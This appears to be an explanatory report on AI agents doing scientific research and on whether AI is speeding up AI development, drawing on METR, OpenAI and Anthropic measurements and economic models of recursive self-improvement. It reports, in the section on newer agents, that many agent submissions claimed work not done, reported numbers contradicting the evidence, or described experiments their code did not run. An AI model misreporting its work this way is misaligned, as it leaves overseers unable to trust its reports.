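The team also tested the system in real peer review at a 2025 ICLR workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which invites papers about methods that unexpectedly failed. With the organizers' consent, the team submitted three papers. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI, but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the organizers said they would very likely have accepted it. The other two fell short of the threshold. The team withdrew the papers, as planned.

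The successful paper describes an attempt to help a network combine familiar parts in new ways by penalizing large changes in its internal state from one piece of input to the next. The penalty did not help with simple arithmetic expressions. This negative result suited the workshop, but most new ideas fail, so failures are easier to find than improvements. A failure is informative only if people had good reason to expect success and the test was fair.

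The workshop was also fairly easy to get into, accepting 70% of submissions compared with 32% at the main conference. The team's own researchers judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. If each paper had an independent 70% chance of acceptance, there was a 97% chance that at least one would get in. One success in three therefore shows that the system can write an acceptable workshop paper, but not that it does so reliably.

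People had also selected the submissions, filtering the system's output at every stage and choosing three papers that fitted the topic, had working code that matched the idea, and were correctly formatted. Nobody edited the papers. Lu and colleagues argue that without this filtering the system would have produced the same papers, along with others, at a higher total cost. That is true, but the success rate then depends on how much of the output people discarded.

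### Failed experiments and newer agents

In early 2025, Joeran Beel and colleagues independently tested the first version of The AI Scientist. Five of its 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (IO+, 2026) cites this failure rate as 42%. The system's literature search also misclassified well-known techniques as new ideas.

The tree search came later and addresses the coding errors. Lu and colleagues found that the Automated Reviewer's scores rose with newer language models and with more experiments per paper. It rated papers by the 2025 models close to the borderline for a workshop, but it accepts half of all bad papers.

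Newer agents still make serious mistakes. In October 2026, *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested nine agents on problems from 15 papers, and none of the 135 submissions passed all the checks. The paper did not match its code in 90 submissions, the reported numbers contradicted the evidence in 85, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. The standard is strict, because one failed check fails the whole submission. About a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's submissions came close, failing no more than a tenth of the checks.

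Other failures come from poor judgement. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The researchers who had written those papers reviewed the agents' papers on a scale of 1 to 6, and gave one a 2 and the other a 1. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after tests on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Automatic reviews identified many of the faults that the reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

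Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Still, these agents gave up on ideas far sooner than the strongest agents in the NanoGPT speedrun, which had a clear score to guide them.

### Nearly 1,000 agents on alphaXiv

A much larger experiment ran from August 19 to November 12, 2026, on alphaXiv, a site where researchers discuss preprints. Thirty-five laboratories ran 936 agents, which exchanged about 9,500 messages and produced 936 studies with code and data. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports that each agent typically took one study from reading the literature to publication. Many of the studies were about the later stages of training language models or how the models work internally, so a good new method could have helped developers.

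*Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* gives the scores from two AI judges, which compared 202 of the studies with similar human preprints without knowing who had written them:

| Average score out of 10 | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
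| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

Times Higher Education reports that the experiment also found that 89% of the human papers introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. If this is right, the small gap in the judges' novelty scores greatly understates the difference.

The scores for rigour are also doubtful because a paper can describe a careful experiment that its code does not carry out, and a judge that reads only the paper will not notice. Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* reports that when important review comments led to checks of the code and data, the checks reversed the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. Since these cases had already drawn serious comments, the rate across all the studies may be lower. One laboratory's agents founded a journal whose reviewers ran the code and caught flaws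 that reviews of the text had missed. Agents also often publicly withdrew mistaken claims before publishing.

AI judges are no more dependable on novelty in other studies. In *rTaste* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol searched the literature and judged 415 experiments that agents had proposed as follow-ups to papers. Claude called 93% of them distinct from earlier work, while GPT-6.1 Sol called 72% distinct. The two gave the same label about 77% of the time, when chance alone would have produced 69%. This is a kappa of 0.27, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) adds that automatic checks often reach the right verdict for weak reasons and miss earlier work scattered over several papers.

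In the alphaXiv studies, the laboratories chose the models, broad themes and budgets, while the agents chose the hypotheses, experiments and analyses. People later sorted through the results to decide which mattered. When people gave no direction, the agents mostly worked with small open models and slight variations on existing benchmarks. The laboratories themselves reported how much they had intervened, so the agents may have had more help than the reports suggest.

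### Co-Scientist and Robin

Google's Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses for people to test. Juraj Gottweis and colleagues introduced it in February 2025, and Nature published their study in 2026. A scientist describes a goal, and agents based on Gemini write hypotheses, criticize them and combine the better ones. The system ranks the hypotheses in a tournament. A model compares two at a time, and the winner gains rating points, as in chess.

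Co-Scientist's best-known result concerns pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria inside virus-like shells. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years finding out how the same pieces reach very different species. They had confirmed their answer in the laboratory but had not yet published it. They gave Co-Scientist the question, and within two days its top hypothesis matched their answer. The DNA makes its own shell but takes tails from many kinds of virus, and the tail determines which bacteria it can enter.

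However, much of the answer had already been published. A 2023 paper from the same team had reported that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses, and the team had given Co-Scientist that paper. The remaining step was to infer that the tails could come from viruses of different species. Penadés told New Scientist that everything had been published in separate bits and that the system had put them together.

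Google also asked Co-Scientist for existing compounds that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Experts chose which suggestions to test. KIRA6, a compound with no earlier laboratory evidence of working against this cancer, slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in a dish. Co-Scientist also proposed drugs to treat liver scarring. They worked in lab-grown liver tissue, but one specialist told New Scientist that all of them were already known to reduce scarring.

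Robin, from the non-profit FutureHouse, also analyses the experimental results and uses them to propose the next experiment. FutureHouse announced it in May 2025 with a project on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping the cells behind the retina clear away debris and suggested drugs that might do this. In the first tests, which people ran, a compound that blocks an enzyme called ROCK increased the cells' uptake of debris. Robin then proposed measuring the compound's effect on gene activity and trying similar drugs. One of these, ripasudil, worked even better.

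Doctors in Japan already used ripasudil for glaucoma, and a 2015 study had linked ROCK to macular degeneration through its effect on immune cells. FutureHouse said that nobody had proposed ripasudil for the dry form. The connection is new in the same way as the one Don Swanson made between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, and it still needs a clinical trial. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) notes that Robin ranks the candidates and people choose which ones to test in the laboratory.

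### A chemical reaction found in a month

People did the laboratory work for Co-Scientist and Robin, but the chemistry company Molecule.one has built a robotic laboratory used mainly by its AI platform, Maria. In June 2026, OpenAI described connecting GPT-5.4 to Maria with the open-ended goal of improving one of several important types of reaction. The model chose a difficult version of a reaction that forms carbon-nitrogen bonds, and proposed adding a mild oxidant. People wrote the prompts, selected the proposal and made limited corrections. When chemists repeated representative reactions by hand, yields rose for 11 of 14 pairs of starting compounds and more than doubled for eight, according to R&D World.

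Google DeepMind and Molecule.one then tried to develop a new chemical process, which IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现* describes. The project began on October 2, 2026. The researchers asked Gemini 4 and Maria to look for valuable new reagents and to design a process that takes place in a single container, which keeps costs down. Within three days, the system had a detailed plan to join two common building blocks of drugs by removing a nitrogen atom, leaving a direct bond between two carbon atoms.

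On October 12, Maria planned 384 experiments in half an hour. Chemists adjusted the plan before the robots carried it out. The experiments made some promising intermediate products, but the nitrogen stayed in place. Chemists then analysed the products and found that two ingredients in nearly all the experiments reacted badly with each other, which neither they nor the AI had predicted. One of the AI's designs happened not to use that pair, and it worked.

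The chemists ran some confirmatory experiments by hand and asked the system to replace the faulty ingredient. In the next round, 37 of 96 attempts succeeded. In the last round, six of seven single-container reactions gave the intended product. By November 1, the team had shown that the process works with a wide range of starting compounds. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* calls this "near-autonomous" research. That seems fair for the planning but less so for the diagnosis, because it was the chemists' analysis that got the project working again. The AI also misread some of the papers it cited.

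The idea also had a precedent in a reagent that deletes nitrogen atoms from amines, which Mark Levin's group at the University of Chicago published in 2021. The main advance therefore seems to be doing the whole process in one container, which is still useful. Running the reaction in the laboratory was a much clearer test than a reviewer's judgment could be, because it showed whether the reaction made the product.

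### A proposed theory of quantum gravity

The AI-assisted work closest to theory building is a November 2026 preprint on quantum gravity. General relativity describes gravity, while quantum mechanics describes matter and the other forces. Physicists can combine the two by treating gravity as small ripples on a fixed background, where the smallest ripples are particles called gravitons. But at high energies, the calculations give infinite answers that the usual methods cannot remove.

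Chandrasekaran (2026), in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, starts from a region called a causal diamond, which consists of everything that can receive light from one event and send light to a later one. He first solves the classical equations that restrict gravity on the diamond's boundary, leaving a smaller set of independent quantities. He then turns these into quantum quantities. To describe a larger region, he joins diamonds by matching the quantum states on their shared boundaries and summing over all the possibilities. The preprint derives four main results:

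- The calculation for creating and destroying a pair of gravitons gives a finite answer.
- A diamond of limited size has a finite number of independent states.
- The entropy of a black hole is a quarter of its surface area in natural units, as Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking found in the 1970s, plus a small correction that Ashoke Sen had calculated another way.
- At low energies, Einstein's equations return, with the first quantum corrections.

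A simple integral shows how a finite answer can look infinite. For any positive G,

∫₁^∞ dk / (k(1 + Gk)) = ln(1 + 1/G)

The right-hand side is finite. But expanding the expression in powers of G before integrating makes the first term the integral of 1/k, which grows without limit. Chandrasekaran finds that the graviton calculation also becomes infinite if he expands first in the strength of gravity.

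Chandrasekaran works for both OpenAI and Stanford. According to *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026), he spent several months on the work with GPT-6 Astra, using computing resources from OpenAI. This is apparently the 400-million-token effort that Defector counted as a failure. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) reports that the model helped with some of the calculations and proofs. In an October talk about a different project, Chandrasekaran said that the scientist chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges the answers, while agents calculate, explore alternatives and check arguments. If he divided the work the same way here, the preprint is evidence that a model can help develop a theory, but not that it can conceive one.

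### Praise, objections and a possible test

Most of the early praise was for the effort. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admiring Chandrasekaran's courage in pursuing something others thought impossible. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri pointed to the huge amount of material in the paper, which would have taken years to produce before AI.

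Other physicists were much harsher. Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London wrote that the work does not come close to a quantum theory of gravity and solves none of the serious problems. He also had Claude review the paper, and it listed more than a dozen problems. Oppenheim supports a rival theory, according to Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica*, but that does not make his objections wrong. Hontas Farmer, an astrophysicist in Chicago, complained that the paper contains no testable hypotheses and overlaps with many published ideas.

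Peter Woit called the paper worthless and a publicity stunt, but he does not dismiss all physics done with AI. In October, in *AI and Chiral Fermions*, he wrote with interest about a preprint by Nathaniel Craig, a particle physicist visiting OpenAI. Craig proposed a way to extend a 1998 method for making part of particle physics mathematically rigorous, and GPT-6 Astra led the proof. Craig's problem was much better defined than the one in the paper Woit criticized, and Craig could have the model check parts of the argument in Lean.

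The most important technical objection to Chandrasekaran's paper concerns a basic symmetry of general relativity, which is that the laws of physics do not depend on the choice of coordinates. A theory can lose such a symmetry when physicists turn it into a quantum theory. *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* summarizes a critic's complaint that the paper assumes the symmetry as an axiom without proving that any consistent theory satisfies all the axioms.

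The critic also doubts that solving the classical equations first leads to a single quantum theory. The order in which position and momentum are multiplied doesn't matter in classical physics but does in quantum mechanics, so two ways of writing the same classical formula can produce different quantum theories. Xataka lists further gaps that the preprint acknowledges: it covers only space without matter, and its argument that a diamond has any states at all relies on a plausible but unproved step.

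Physicists could resolve much of this without an experiment, by proving that the symmetry survives or finding a calculation in which it fails, and by deriving the graviton result independently. They would also need to add matter to the theory. If it passed these tests, it would join string theory and loop quantum gravity as a serious candidate for a theory of quantum gravity.

Choosing between the candidates would take observations. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), which a theoretical physicist wrote days before the preprint appeared, contrasts two successes of general relativity. The theory explained a known drift in Mercury's orbit, and it predicted how far the Sun would bend starlight before astronomers measured the effect in 1919. Chandrasekaran's formula for black-hole entropy is weaker evidence than either, because nobody has measured a black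 hole's entropy. The match with Sen's correction is a worthwhile check, but it compares one theoretical calculation with another, and Chandrasekaran knew the answer he hoped to find.

If a theory made a prediction that differed from those of its rivals, and a measurement then confirmed it, that would be far stronger evidence. Such a measurement may be a long way off, because quantum effects of gravity should become strong only at energies about 10^15 times those of the largest particle collider. Experiments on small models could test a theory of scaling far sooner.

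## Whether AI research is speeding up AI progress

Discoveries that help a company build its next model sooner could together have a much larger effect than any one of them alone. Only the companies have good data on whether this is happening, and they keep most of it secret. But in autumn 2026, Anthropic gave an outside group access to many of its internal records, and OpenAI published some of its own measurements.

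### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic's research from August 12 to October 29. Anthropic shared test scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and compute, and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. METR is a nonprofit funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

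METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing the other evidence, most of the METR staff on the project also thought that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but they would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

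The estimate relies partly on models that are not public. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The company had earlier put the acceleration at 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models. Mowshowitz points out that the data from the public models alone would also fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change of pace.

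METR gives reasons why 1.9 could be too high. The index covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade, so progress on messier work may have been slower. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. But some growth rates have risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated gains in practical use.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted METR's report of about 100 pages, removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR concedes that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions, but argues that revealing what drives the speed-up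 would show other developers how to go faster.

### How much of it AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but compute could still have contributed at its old rate. Suppose that Anthropic's earlier rate of progress was 1, with half coming from more compute and half from better methods and data. If compute's contribution stayed at 0.5, the contribution from methods and data must have grown from 0.5 to 1.4 for the total to reach 1.9. Methods and data would then be improving nearly three times as fast as before.

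Hiring, new data or a single research breakthrough could also have started the acceleration, but according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, these cannot explain why it lasted. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.) METR's best guess is that AI now causes about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that Anthropic would be improving at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. METR calls the 80% estimate very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it, so it is much weaker evidence than the 1.9 figure.

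AI has sped up AI progress mainly by assisting people. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But METR found signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

Anthropic's staff report far larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people gave little thought to their answers and a faster researcher does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. Even the fourfold gain that staff had reported in April drew doubts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that, taken literally, this gain would mean Anthropic would be just as well off without AI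 if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considered that very unlikely.

Under its own safety rules, Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August, the company did not believe that its models had reached this point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

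### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI announced in September that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 hours for every hour that OpenAI's researchers worked. Agents had taken on more work at every stage of research since January, but they still did little high-level planning. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that writing code was by far their largest use.

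In *Research acceleration*, a report from November, OpenAI estimated how often agents finish a research task without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks the researchers hand over. The rates also vary widely with the kind of work, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives two of the figures below:

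| Task | Done without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) describes the answers. The pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas in GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. They said they developed some of the ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed two months later, in conversation with Codex. One researcher credited Codex with key insights, and another's idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on the later training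 stages and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

These are a few recollections from inside the company, but they are unusually relevant. A better theory of scaling would matter most in pretraining, and the contributions there went beyond writing code.

OpenAI's capability scores show much less acceleration than Anthropic's. On OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's index, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. But Epoch AI's figure already includes the gains from the first reasoning models, and the companies' indexes may differ. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks, where AI has been improving fastest.

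### Faster engineering without a new theory

A company can speed up its progress without understanding training any better by testing more ideas, because researchers usually have more than they can test. Suppose that one idea in 20 works, and that each success makes training 3% more efficient. A team that tests 100 ideas a year finds five good ones, which together raise efficiency by 16%. If agents let the team test 400 ideas of the same quality, it finds 20 good ones and raises efficiency by 81%.

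Agents can also reduce the time and computing power each test needs. Tom's Hardware reports on an Anthropic test in which each new model tries to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Gains are much smaller on code that engineers have already optimized. AlphaEvolve, for example, cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Much of the benefit comes from more routine work. OpenAI's researchers can now build an experimental tool in a day instead of several days, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. An agent that watches a training run overnight can also catch a fault before it wastes many hours of chip time.

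The amount of code engineers write is not a reliable measure of how much research has sped up. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each added eight times as much code per day as before coding agents. The company says in *When AI builds itself* that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, argues that the eightfold increase in code still implies a large gain. Suppose a researcher used to spend half the day writing code and half on other work that AI does not speed up. If every line of code required a fixed amount of that other work, even instant coding could at most double the amount of code. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that researchers are using code in place of other work, for example by testing an idea right away instead of first considering whether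 it is worth testing. The argument assumes that the extra code is worth having, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with its assumptions.

### When compute runs short

Experiments need chips as well as people or agents to run them. Economists often describe such a combination with a formula like

R = L^a × E^(1−a)

where R is research output, L is research labor (human or AI), and E is the compute available for experiments. The exponent a measures how much labor matters. If a is one half, ten times the labor with the same compute raises output by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

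The result changes completely if labor cannot replace compute. When every experiment needs a fixed amount of each, and the chips are already busy, ten times the labor adds nothing. A more general formula covers both cases:

R = [½L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. As σ approaches 1, the formula reduces to the simpler one with a = 1/2. The table shows research output as a multiple of its starting level when compute stays fixed.

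| How easily labor replaces compute | Ten times the labor | A hundred times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (σ = 0) | 1 | 1 |
| With difficulty (σ = 0.5) | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 3.2 | 10 |
| Easily (σ = 2) | 4.3 | 30 |

If σ is 0.5, adding labor without adding chips can at most double the output. If σ is 2, a huge number of agents could speed up research enormously on the same chips.

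Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the choices of AI companies and got opposite answers from two economic models. In the basic model, labor and compute are good substitutes. The second model accounts for the growing amount of compute needed for experiments at the scale of the largest AI models, and it gives a σ of about zero. If a company gets ten times as many chips but its largest models also take ten times as much compute to train, it can run ten times as many experiments of a fixed small size, but no more than before at a tenth of full scale. Whether compute limits research therefore depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones, which is especially difficult for scale-dependent advances.

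Company budgets also give some indirect evidence about the exponent *a* in the simpler formula, because a company that divides its budget efficiently would spend a share *a* of it on labor. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went to researchers' pay. If *a* is one third, ten times the labor raises output by a factor of 2.2.

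A survey of 101 research staff at OpenAI gives a similar figure. It asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its people. If both losses would reduce research output equally, then 0.7^(1−a) = 0.6^a, which makes a about 0.41. Each loss would then cut output by 19%, which implies that the agents raise it by about 23%. The medians of two hypothetical questions are weak evidence, but this estimate fits OpenAI's modest acceleration better than it fits a doubling.

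The same formula can reconcile Anthropic's polls with its test scores. If staff were 12 times as productive but had the same compute for experiments, research output would be only 2.3 to 2.8 times as high, assuming exponents between a third and 0.41.

AI agents also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. By October, the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent time a day at customer prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. In August, OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person, but they had gained both better agents and more compute, so we can't tell from this record which mattered more.

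METR saw no evidence that compute or data would seriously limit Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. This is the most direct evidence against a near-term compute bottleneck, but METR is not confident in its conclusion. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and others can't check the conclusion because of the redactions.

### When ideas get harder to find

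Even with enough chips, research could slow down because the easy discoveries come first. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady improvement has required ever more research effort. Something similar seems to have happened in AI. They roughly estimate that the number of researchers, the compute used for research and the efficiency of training each tripled every year. Efficiency kept growing at a constant rate only because the effort grew too, so in effect each doubling of efficiency took twice as much work as the one before.

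This can cancel the benefit of better AI researchers. Suppose a company stops hiring and buying chips, so that its research effort grows only because its AI improves. If the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, the later ones depend on how much each doubling adds to research effort:

| Research effort after each doubling | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
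| 1.5 times as great | 6 months | 8 | 10.7 | 14.2 |
| 2 times as great | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2.5 times as great | 6 months | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.1 |

In the top row, AI makes researchers much more productive, but progress still slows down because the problems get harder faster than the AI gets better. In the bottom row, each improvement speeds up the next. The doubling times in that row never add up to more than 30 months, however many doublings there are, so the model predicts infinite efficiency after two and a half years. In reality, something else would stop the growth first.

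### Whether progress could sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues call the bottom case a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even when the number of people and chips stays fixed. They estimated how far AI is from this point. Doubling the efficiency of training adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For research effort to double as well, each point has to raise it by roughly 15%.

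They then roughly estimated the actual gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025. If Anthropic's researchers went from no gain to the fourfold gain they reported in April 2026, each point added about 9%, which almost exactly matches the top row of the table. The team thinks the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain per point is probably lower.

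A loop this weak could still speed up research a lot. At 9% per point, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of about 0.56%, then another 0.32%, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3%. As long as the supplies of people and chips keep growing at their usual rates, progress would eventually be about 2.3 times as fast as it would be without the feedback. So Anthropic's roughly doubled pace does not show that its progress has become self-sustaining.

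The threshold may not be far away, though. The 9% figure is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to rise as models improve. They also completed their estimate before METR published the scores of Anthropic's newest models.

Forecasts range widely, partly because they are about different events:

- In a METR survey in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) 8%, that effective compute, which combines computing power with efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029.
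- Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system that could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028 at 60% in May 2026.
- Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data after METR's report and got Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027.

The last two forecasts are about automating research, which would not necessarily speed it up. An AI system could replace every researcher at a company, but the research problems could still get harder faster than the system improves.

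AI could also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training has two stages that cost the same, and agents make one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost falls from 1 to 0.55, so training becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that stage cost nothing, training would be only twice as efficient as before. The result would be a growth spurt that at first looks just like a lasting acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts because AI helps most where results are easy to check, such as making code run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

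Progress could also stall if the best new methods depend on large amounts of compute, as the largest past advances did, because agents might discover them long before anyone had enough chips to benefit. But researchers may have found those earlier methods because they were looking for ways to use their growing supply of compute. Agents at a company with a fixed supply of chips might look for different methods.

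Chips may also become harder to get for reasons unrelated to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

Neither side has decisive evidence. The case for bottlenecks relies heavily on data from before agents did much research, while outsiders mostly cannot see the company data behind the case for continued acceleration. Later scores could help show which side is right. If AI has moved Anthropic to a faster but steady pace, its scores should keep rising at about the present rate as long as its staff and compute grow as before. If progress has become self-sustaining, the scores should rise faster with each generation of models, even in a year when the company adds few people or chips.
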